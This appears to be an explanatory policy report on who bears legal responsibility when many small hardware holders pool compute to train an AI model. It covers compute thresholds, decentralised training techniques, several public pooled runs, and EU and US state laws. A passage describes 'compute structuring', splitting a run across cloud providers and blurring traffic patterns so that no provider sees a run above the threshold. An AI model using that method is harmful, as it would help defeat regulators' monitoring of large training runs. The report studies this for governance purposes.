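# Collective liability for small and distributed holders of AI compute

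## What are compute and hardware thresholds, and why do small holders fall below them?

Collective liability for AI compute is the legal responsibility that owners of computing hardware could share for an AI model they trained together. Several laws and proposals for regulating powerful AI apply only above a set amount of computing power. This works well enough when a company trains a model in its own data centre, but less well when a thousand owners each lend a few machines to one training run, because every owner can stay below the threshold while the run as a whole far exceeds it.

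### Training thresholds and hardware thresholds

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, distinguish two meanings of "compute", the hardware that runs AI systems and the amount of calculation that goes into a task. The usual unit for the amount is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a basic piece of arithmetic, such as an addition, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into making a model. Chip speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo and colleagues liken the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

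Chips differ in speed, so researchers measure their capacity in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 989 trillion operations per second for calculations with 16-bit numbers. The paper contains an annotated draft treaty, and much of the arithmetic below comes from the treaty's notes.

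A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has legal duties. A hardware threshold is an amount of chip capacity or memory above which the owner of a cluster (a set of connected chips) must register it or accept monitoring. The United States briefly had both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The requirement also covered any cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

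Simple multiplication connects the two kinds of threshold:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds of running time

Scher and colleagues assume that a cluster of 16 H100s uses 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the chips' speed, and that the chips reach half of their top speed. These adjustments cancel out, so each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second. The cluster then needs 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The draft treaty relies on this delay. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP but require monitoring only of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, because a smaller cluster would have to run without interruption for years to break the ban. Holders could shorten the delay by pooling their clusters. Five hundred clusters of 16 H100s, working together with no loss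 of efficiency, would perform 10^24 operations in about a day and a half.

### Why regulators chose compute, and why they left small holders out

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for regulating AI through compute. The amount of compute is one of the most reliable signs of what a model will be able to do, and governments can track it. A training cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their specifications. An owner can also deny others access to a chip, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm or dataset once others have copied it. Researchers' skill matters too, but no one has a good way to measure it.

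The trade in chips and computing time is also concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the supply chain, reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, though it cites work from 2021 for that figure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65 percent of the world cloud computing market, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). That share covers all cloud services, most of which probably still have little to do with AI, so it is only a rough guide to who holds AI chips. Still, a regulator who wants to watch large-scale training can start with a short list of companies.

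Small holders fall below the thresholds largely because the people who propose thresholds intend to exempt them. Pistillo and colleagues see an advantage in a training threshold that singles out potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. Heim and Koessler (2024) similarly argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that models requiring more compute cost more to develop, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money. They add that as compute gets cheaper over time, more actors can cross a fixed threshold.

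Small holdings of chips are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a hundred high-end gaming cards, which are ordinary consumer goods, have the computing power of 33 H100s. A regulator who set a threshold low enough to verify the use of a few dozen AI chips would therefore have to make sure nobody was secretly assembling a hundred gaming cards.

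Proposals set very different hardware thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that data centres should register if they consume more than 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s. That is about 60 times the limit in the draft treaty and a hundredth of the limit in the American order. Who counts as a small holder therefore depends on the threshold. A university with 500 H100s would have to declare them under the draft treaty but not under the other two thresholds.

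All of these arguments assume that a large training run needs a large cluster in one place. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that large runs might become harder to detect if training across many data centres, or on lower-quality hardware, became more viable.

### Distributed training, decentralised training and compute structuring

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two terms that policy writers often use as synonyms. In distributed training, one entity coordinates a run across several distant sites, often because it is hard to get enough electricity at a single location. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way. In decentralised training, a community supplies the hardware and no central entity coordinates the work. Its supporters hope to build collectively owned models that could compete with those of the largest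 companies.

Both can use data parallelism. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own portion of the data, then the sites exchange and average the resulting changes to keep the copies in sync. Older methods required an exchange after every small batch of data, over very fast cables. Newer methods need far less communication, which makes it possible to use ordinary internet connections.

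A training run with "no central entity" would have neither a server through which all the copies synchronise nor an organisation that assigns tasks and monitors the machines. Newcomers would join without anyone's approval, other members would check their work using cryptographic proofs, and the run would continue when machines dropped out. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol had fully reached that state by mid-2025. They nevertheless use INTELLECT-1, a model from the startup Prime Intellect, as their example of decentralised training, because their diagram sorts runs by the number of contributors and locations, not by whether anyone is in charge. That omission is serious for questions of liability, because a firm that admits contributors and merges their results is a defendant a court can identify.

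The same techniques make it easier to evade a threshold on purpose. Kryś and colleagues call splitting a training run into smaller workloads "compute structuring". A malicious actor could run these workloads in parallel at different cloud companies so that none of them sees a run above the threshold. The name comes from money laundering, where "structuring" means breaking up a large sum into deposits small enough that the bank doesn't have to report them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws this comparison and uses the wider law on money laundering as one model for its proposal. Banks must verify their customers' identities and keep records of what they do, and compute providers could do the same.

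Structuring would be hard for a single cloud company to detect. The company might notice a customer's machines exchanging large volumes of data with outside addresses at regular intervals, but it would need information from its competitors to learn that the machines at the other end belonged to the same run. Kryś and colleagues add that the customer could delay some exchanges to blur the pattern. They think structuring has become much more feasible, but say they do not know how likely anyone is to try it.

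### Three cases that need different rules

Structuring involves one actor splitting a whole training run into pieces, whereas a pool forms when several holders combine hardware they already own to work on one run. These holders may have no wish to hide anything. A rule written for one situation can easily fail to cover the other, and pools also differ in whether anyone organises them.

When one actor hides by splitting its compute across many sites, regulators need a rule that adds up the compute at all the sites, and investigators who can find out who rented the machines. They do not need group liability for this case. The cloud companies may deserve a penalty for careless record-keeping, but they did not intend to train a model together.

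An organised pool of independent holders has a coordinator, and legislators can place the duties on the coordinator, the holders or both. The coordinator knows the size of the run and can refuse to start it. A holder may know only what his own machines are doing. But the coordinator may be a small company with little money, or may be in a country that does not cooperate, while the holders own valuable hardware.

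When a pool has no organiser, the obvious people to pursue are the holders, perhaps along with whoever wrote the software. If a law places its duties on "the developer", there may be nobody who fits that term. Group liability would be most useful for these pools but also hardest to apply, because no one approved the members and there may be no list of them.

### A pool of 1,000 holders

Suppose that 1,000 holders openly announce a joint training run and each contributes eight H100s, which cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. A small firm or a university laboratory is more likely to spend that much than a hobbyist, although about 24 high-end gaming cards would provide the same computing power. On the figures that Sastry and colleagues use, an eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, far too little to stand out as a data centre.

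Eight chips work half as fast as sixteen, so each holder takes 14.6 days to perform 10^22 operations. In 29 days, each holder performs about 2×10^22 and the pool performs 2×10^25. This is an upper limit, because it ignores losses from slow connections. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 operations.

The table compares one holder and the whole pool with the thresholds above. A value over 1 means the total exceeds the threshold.

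| Threshold | One holder, as a multiple of the line | The pool, as a multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, hardware: 16 H100-equivalents | 0.5 | 500 |
| Proposed registration, hardware: about 1,000 H100s | 0.008 | 8 |
| Revoked US order, hardware: about 100,000 H100s | 0.00008 | 0.08 |
| Draft treaty, training that needs approval: 10^22 FLOP | 2 | 2,000 |
| Draft treaty, forbidden training: 10^24 FLOP | 0.02 | 20 |
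| Revoked US order, training: 10^26 FLOP | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

As one row of the table shows, someone who trained a model alone on eight H100s for 29 days would need approval under the draft treaty, even though the hardware would not be monitored. The hardware figures for the pool also depend on how a cluster is defined. The American order looked only at clusters inside one data centre and would not have combined the holders' hardware, while the draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if their owners have networked them to work together.

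Now suppose that the finished model causes $10 million of damage. Group liability is any rule that lets a claimant collect from members of a group for what one or some of them did. Under several liability, each holder pays only his own share, which is $10,000 if the shares are equal. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full $10 million from any one holder, who may then claim $10,000 from each of the other 999. If a coordinator had agreed to act as surety, promising to answer for the holders' conduct or debts, he would have to pay for those who did not. If 400 of the holders have vanished or gone bankrupt, several liability leaves the victim $4 million short. Joint and several liability shifts that loss to the remaining 600, up to what they can pay, while a surety would bear it because he had agreed to.

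## How much AI training can many small holders do together?

The figures for the imagined pool of 1,000 holders left out the network connections between them. Those connections are the main technical obstacle to pooled training, though several groups have now trained models in public over ordinary internet lines.

### Why training needs constant communication

A language model is a long list of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next word and calculate how every parameter should change to reduce the error. This list of changes, called the gradient, has one entry for each parameter, so it is as long as the model.

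In ordinary data parallelism, the sites have to average their gradients at every step. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3 over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. The model has 671 billion parameters, so each exchange would last about 8 days. Its training took about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

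Data centres avoid the problem by using links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. They also have a stable set of machines, which matters because no chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished. Machines still fail, and one run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (cited in Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). In a pool, owners can also unplug their machines whenever they like, so a run that halted at every departure would make little progress.

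### Local steps with occasional averaging

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site work alone for longer. Every site starts from the same shared model and takes up to several hundred steps on its own text. It then works out how far its parameters have moved from the shared ones. The sites exchange only these differences and average them:

average difference = (difference at site 1 + … + difference at site k) ÷ k

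The average and some momentum from earlier rounds determine the next shared model. Every site copies it and starts again. In the experiment, eight sites produced a model as good as one trained with an exchange at every step, while communicating 500 times less.

Avraham and colleagues explain that such delays do little harm because parameters change slowly. Sites can therefore average their parameters rarely and even a little late, whereas a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it.

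Sites can also compress what they send. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, cut traffic 400-fold by using 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones and exchanging them only every 100 steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compressed each exchange more heavily. Each site sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096, very coarsely rounded, and carried the remainder over to later rounds. This made each exchange 146 times smaller, and the sites needed to exchange data only every 30 steps.

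Both methods require every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home graphics cards once the model is large. The startup Pluralis Research, where Avraham and colleagues work, instead divides the model's layers into stages and gives each machine one stage. The machines pass compressed intermediate results from one stage to the next. Each contributor then has only part of the model, which could affect what a court thinks he knew or controlled.

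### What slow connections cost

Training across many sites is less efficient partly because chips wait while the sites exchange data. In the INTELLECT-1 run, sites trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges. Their chips were busy 96 percent of the time when all the sites were in the United States, and 83 percent when they were spread over three continents. Covenant-72B is seven times larger, but its exchanges took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so its chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time.

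Larger pools also seem to learn less from the same amount of compute. Douillard and colleagues found no loss with eight sites, but Epoch AI interprets later research on the method as showing that eight sites do about as well as one site with two-thirds of their combined compute. If the loss kept growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre, though this extrapolates far beyond any run so far. By the same extrapolation, the imagined pool of 1,000 holders would need nearly four times as much, so its 2×10^25 operations would be worth about 5×10^24 in a data centre.

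Training thresholds apply to the total number of operations, including wasted ones, so this inefficiency doesn't help a pool stay below them. A pool reaches a threshold with a weaker model than a data centre would.

### What public runs have achieved

The table shows three training runs that their organisers announced publicly. Its two right-hand columns compare them with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the strictest duties on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, and with 10^26, the threshold in the revoked American order. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model is trained on. The compute figure for Covenant-72B is an estimate based on a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token.

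| Run | Parameters and tokens | Training compute | Contributors | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (October–November 2024) | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 30 sponsors, up to 14 machines at once | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (published March 2026) | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | at least 70, about 17 at once | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 3.1×10^22 | 330 machines, about 60 at once | 0.3% | 0.03% |

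All three are far below both thresholds. They would still have needed approval under the draft treaty, whose lower limit is 10^22, and Covenant-72B used about half the compute that the treaty would forbid outright. They are even further below the leading companies' models. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI had released that July. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs, and the leading companies have released stronger models since, so the gap has probably not narrowed.

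Quality has improved more than the table suggests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, Lidin and colleagues measured 67.1 percent for Covenant-72B and 32.7 percent for INTELLECT-1. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent but did better than Covenant-72B on several tests of common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differ in their training data. Pluralis-8B was mainly a test of the system. Its prediction error stayed slightly higher than in a comparison run on a dedicated cluster, and it trained about 63 percent as efficiently as a data centre would.

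Compute alone does not guarantee a capable model. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from another pool, took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 by the same rule of thumb. It scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

Small holders may be more useful after the main training is over. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they rarely have to wait for each other. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes such a run on an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in it. However, Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the trained model seemed to do worse than the original, though they do not know whether pooling machines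 was the cause.

### How large could pools become?

Volunteers have assembled much larger pools for other work. Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, had 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. Epoch AI puts its top speed at 2.43×10^18 operations per second. In 100 days at that speed, it would perform about 2×10^25 operations, twice the European line.

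Kryś and colleagues warn against converting this figure directly into AI training. Folding@home could send each volunteer a separate piece of simulation and wait for the answer, so the machines did not need to keep a shared model synchronized, and a slow machine did not hold up the rest. The total also equals the top speed of only about 2,500 H100s, less than a third of the hardware in the imagined pool, even before allowing for differences in the type of arithmetic. A thousand holders with good servers can therefore matter more than several hundred thousand hobbyists.

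Epoch AI estimates that the largest pools could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, using Folding@home as the lower reference point and Bitcoin as the higher. Bitcoin's participants own about $30 billion of equipment and buildings. Their machines cannot train language models, so the comparison assumes that AI pools could attract similar sums, enough to buy a data centre able to perform a training run of about 3×10^27 FLOP. This assumption is the weaker part of the estimate, since Bitcoin pays its participants directly and no AI pool has shown that it can pay on that scale.

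Pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies. If both rates continued, pools would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts they will find enough hardware to catch up this decade. The 2026 runs do not show growth at that 20-fold rate. Covenant-72B is about as large as the biggest runs Epoch AI had already counted, and Pluralis-8B is much smaller.

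A pool can cross a fixed threshold long before it matches the leading companies. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 210 times as much to reach 10^26. At 20-fold annual growth, pools would reach 10^25 in about one year and 10^26 in just under two. At 5-fold growth, they would need about two years to reach 10^25 and a little over three to reach 10^26. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines how feasible compute structuring would be for runs as large as those of the leading companies.

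### Who controls real pools?

In all three runs, someone decided whose work went into the model. Prime Intellect recruited sponsors to donate machines for INTELLECT-1 and admitted only contributors it had approved. The machines shared a private network, and any that sent no signal for six seconds was removed from a central record. When four of the twelve machines dropped out at the same time, the organisers restarted the run from a saved copy. The sponsors included companies such as Hugging Face, but the INTELLECT-1 report lists many others only by their online handles, so a claimant would need Prime Intellect's help to find them.

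Covenant-72B was open to anyone with a suitable server, which in practice meant one with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. The startup Covenant AI ran it on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose members already supplied computing power for AI tasks. Contributors earned rewards for useful work. A program called a validator tested their submissions and chose at most 20 for each round. On average, about 24 contributors submitted work each round and 17 had it accepted. The developers also changed the training settings when progress slowed, so they directed the run even though they did not approve its members in advance. They knew the members mainly by registration numbers that could change hands, so the count of 70 members is a minimum.

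Pluralis Research had the tightest control, although its run was nominally open to all. A single service, the Authorizer, checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it a part of the model and issued a credential that soon expired. The company could expel a contributor by refusing to renew it. Hundreds of would-be contributors applied, from 612 internet addresses. The Authorizer admitted machines from 208 of those addresses, and it turned requests away mostly because the run was full. Another program kept a lasting record of which machines took part and when. Contributors could see how they ranked against each other. Avraham and colleagues hope that future contributors will share in the value of the models they train.

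Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. Only its machines ran the first and last stages, and those machines made up about 30 percent of the pool's capacity. It had other machines in the remaining five stages and saved copies of all seven, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full model. Pluralis could have ended the run by switching off its machines in either the first or the last stage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", but they want to remove the need for a central organiser eventually.

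Individual contributors had no comparable power. When many of them left Pluralis-8B at once, training recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. A holder who discovers that a run is dangerous can withdraw their own machines but probably cannot stop the run. The organiser can stop it, but contributors to INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B already held complete copies of the model. This problem is part of the wider debate about AI with "no off-switch".

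These organisers are identifiable, but they may not be able to pay for much harm. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Prime Intellect had raised $20 million from investors and Pluralis $7.6 million. Pluralis could not have covered the $10 million loss in the earlier example unless it had raised more since or carried insurance.

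## Whom do current rules hold responsible for a pooled training run?

Current rules on powerful AI mostly place duties on whoever develops a model, such as testing it, publishing documents about it and reporting serious accidents. They contain little about compensation. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, gives private citizens no new right to sue, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. These rules would therefore determine who in the pool owes a duty to the authorities, but not who pays for the $10 million loss in the earlier example.

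Who is held responsible depends on small differences in the rules' wording. Some rules add up all the compute that went into a model. Others also depend on how much compute a particular person used, which is hard to apply when a thousand people each supplied a little.

### The European Union counts compute model by model

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and a stricter set for the most capable of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* explain how the Commission intends to apply both. It published them on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They do not cover the EU's separate liability laws.

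As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause widespread harm, such as to public health or security. The provider must also evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

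The EU's thresholds apply to the model, so dividing the work among more people doesn't change whether the model meets them. The imagined pool's 2×10^25 operations are twice the upper threshold, while each holder's 2×10^22 are a fifth of the lower one. If the EU counted each holder's compute separately, nobody in the pool would count as having trained a general-purpose model.

When developers create a model by averaging parameters, the Commission expects them to count the compute used to produce all the parameters they combined, so the holders could not argue that they had trained a thousand separate models and then averaged them. Developers must also count the compute they use to generate private training data, including data they throw away. This probably covers many of the attempts that contributors generate in pooled reinforcement learning. Developers do not have to count compute used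 for evaluations and failed experiments.

Providers must estimate the total before the main run starts. If they expect it to cross 10^25 operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring it. A pool that admits newcomers cannot be sure of its total in advance. The imagined run would reach 8×10^24 operations in 29 days with 400 holders and need no notification, but with 500 it would reach the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are wrong by up to 30 percent of the reported figure. For the full pool, that allows a range of about 1.5×10^25 to 2.9×10^25, all above the threshold.

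The pool's one fairly good argument against the stricter duties would be that its model does not match the most advanced ones. A provider may argue this, and the Commission will consider test results as well as compute. By the earlier extrapolation, the pool would be so inefficient that a data centre could have trained an equivalent model with about 5×10^24 operations. However, the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safety measures, because the Commission sees them as managing the risk rather than proving there is none.

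### The coordinator as provider

Under the Act, a "provider" is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. When different people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the European Commission usually considers the coordinator the provider, but the consortium itself may be the provider, depending on the facts.

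This guidance suits the real pools well, because a company ran each of them. Only Covenant-72B, at 4.8×10^23 FLOP, exceeds the Commission's lower threshold. If Covenant AI supplied it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, the company would probably be the provider, and the people who lent machines would have no duties. An open-source licence could exempt the company from keeping technical documentation, but it would still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

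Treating the consortium as the provider is harder. The Act's definition covers any "other body", which might include a group that never formed a company. Such a group may have no address or bank account, and the Commission does not explain whether it could collect a fine from the members or how it would divide the fine among them.

### When nobody coordinates

Without a coordinator, the Commission would have to look for whoever placed the model on the market, which could be the holder who uploaded it. According to the guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to an online repository is the provider, and the company that hosts the repository is not. A holder who released the pool's model under their own name would resemble that developer, even if they had contributed only a thousandth of the compute. If the model were uploaded anonymously, the Commission would have no one to pursue.

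A business that builds the model into a product could also become responsible. Normally the developer remains the provider, but if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, a business that brings the model there takes over the provider's duties. Members of a pool could write such an exclusion into their licence, and any European firm that ignored it would become the provider. The Commission could then pursue that firm, but not anyone who took part in the training.

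These rules apply only if the model reaches the EU market. The holders' location does not matter, but a provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. Members who kept the model to themselves would not have placed it on the market unless they used it for processes that were essential to a service for others or affected people's rights in the EU.

### Building on someone else's model

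A pool may also start from an existing model, as the organisers of INTELLECT-2 did. The Commission regards someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a proportion because larger models need more compute to learn from the same amount of new data. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

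Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 operations, so a modifier would need to add more than 10^24 to become the provider of the new version. A single holder with eight H100s would take about four years to do that. The pool of 1,000 such holders could do it in a day and a half, and its coordinator would probably be the provider. The provider's duties to keep documentation and publish a data summary would cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the new version did too, and the provider would have to assess and reduce those risks.

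Holders could also work one after another. Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 8×10^24 operations, below the threshold for systemic risk. Ten unrelated groups then improve it in turn, each adding 2×10^24. Training the final model has taken 2.8×10^25 operations in total, but no group has added more than a third of the original compute, so none becomes a provider under the rough test. If the groups were working on the company's behalf, their compute would count as part of the company's own development. For unrelated groups, the Commission could return to the wider test of significant change, but it would then have to decide which group made the significant change.

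### European fines

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. That is about twice what Kryś and colleagues thought Pluralis had raised by 2025. Divided equally among 1,000 holders, it would come to €15,000 each, well under a tenth of what their hardware cost. By early October 2026, the Commission had been able to impose fines for barely two months, so there had been little time for enforcement to show how it would treat a pool.

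### California and the compute that a person "has used"

Three American states have adopted laws with a higher threshold. The laws define a "frontier model" as a broadly useful model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by its developer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed that figure, though analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027. The imagined pool reaches only a fifth of the threshold, so to test the state laws, suppose it grows tenfold, to 10,000 holders who together perform 2×10^26 operations in 29 days.

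California's SB 53, as published on the legal research website Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the 10^26-operation threshold. Each contributor has used 2×10^22 operations, a five-thousandth of that amount. Even a contributor who knew the size of the run and helped to start it would not meet the definition, unless a court decided that they had also "used" everyone else's machines.

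The coordinator fits the definition much better. A coordinator uses hardware that belongs to others, as does an AI company that rents chips from a cloud provider. If only a developer's own hardware counted, any company could escape the law by renting all its hardware. The comparison works best for a pool like the one Pluralis ran, where the organiser assigned work to each machine and could expel it. In a looser pool, the coordinator could argue that the contributors were using their own machines for a shared project. Someone who only published the software and left the holders to organise themselves would have a stronger defence.

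If nobody coordinates the run, there may be no frontier developer as California defines the term, even though the model exceeds the threshold. The same problem could arise between large companies. Two firms that each supplied 6×10^25 operations would together train a frontier model, but neither would have used 10^26 alone. A court might avoid this result by treating their partnership as the "person" that trained the model. SB 53 does not define that word, so the court would have to look elsewhere in California law.

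California legislators will soon have a chance to close the gap. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates needed to certain definitions, including that of "frontier developer", by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. The legislature must adopt an update before it takes effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

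### What counting affiliates adds

SB 53 combines companies only to measure their revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both. A company therefore cannot avoid the additional duties of a large developer by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no income.

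The affiliate rule does not count the revenue of independent holders in a pool towards the coordinator's, because the holders do not control one another. Nor does it combine compute, even for affiliates. If three sister companies each used 4×10^25 operations on a joint run, a prosecutor would have to argue that one of them, or their parent, had used all 1.2×10^26.

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must publish a transparency report before releasing a model and must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Only large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

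Revenue is a poor measure of a pool's size. The enlarged pool's 80,000 H100s would have cost about $2.5 billion at 2025 prices. A coordinator who borrowed them for free and gave the model away might have almost no revenue.

### New York and Illinois treat a group as a person

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the New York State Legislature lists the Act's effective date as January 1, 2027. The Act uses California's definition of a frontier developer, including the words "the person has used", but it defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", along with joint ventures, syndicates and associations. If the 10,000 holders are such a group, the group has used 2×10^26 operations and is a frontier developer, even without a coordinator.

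The Act's definitions do not explain what "acting in concert" requires. Holders who agree to train a model, announce the run and merge their results every half hour would seem to qualify. The argument is weaker for someone who installed a program to earn rewards and never learned what it was training. The Act covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a single contributor in the state might bring the run under the Act.

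It is less clear that New York could fine the group. The penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. The pool's own income would probably fall far short of that, but if the members' separate revenues counted as the group's, an average of just over $50,000 each would be enough. The affiliate rule does not settle whether they count, because the members are not under common control. The group might therefore have to publish a transparency report but face no fine under this provision for failing to do so.

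New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers who had spent at least $100 million on compute, and its penalties were ten times higher than they are now. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes how the 2026 amendment lowered the penalties and introduced California's revenue test. Compute spending would have been a better measure of a large pool's size than revenue, though a court would still have had to decide whose spending to add up.

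Other parts of the Act suggest its drafters had conventional companies in mind. A large, privately owned developer must disclose everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. If the 10,000 holders formed a company with equal shares, each would own 0.01 percent and the list would be empty. The drafters did consider one group that shares AI hardware, the state-backed Empire AI consortium, but exempted it. They also exempted New York's universities when they carry out academic research on AI.

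Illinois legislators sent SB 315 to the governor in June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties on risk frameworks and audits begin a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, also counts a group acting in concert as a person. It defines a frontier developer as any person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power" above the 10^26 threshold, and it leaves out California's separate condition about the person's own compute.

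The coordinator would then qualify by starting the run, regardless of who owned the chips. The two companies that each supplied 6×10^25 operations could no longer avoid qualifying by counting their shares separately. The wording could even cover each of the 10,000 holders, because the 10^26 figure would apply to the whole training run rather than to one person's share. Every holder would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one had happened, and the state might receive the same report thousands of times. A court could avoid this by deciding that someone who lends a machine does not "train" the model.

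### Chips in one building and chips that work together

Hardware rules apply whether or not anyone releases a model, but regulators must define which chips belong to the same cluster. The revoked Executive Order 14110 counted chips together only if they were in a single data centre, so it would not have applied to the pool's combined hardware. Even if the enlarged pool had moved all 80,000 of its H100s into one building, it would have stayed below the order's limit of roughly 100,000. According to Crowell & Moring, compliance with a newer federal order on frontier models is voluntary, and the order leaves the choice of a compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency.

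The draft treaty discussed earlier comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be made safe. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the treaty's definition of a networked cluster. Chips form one if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

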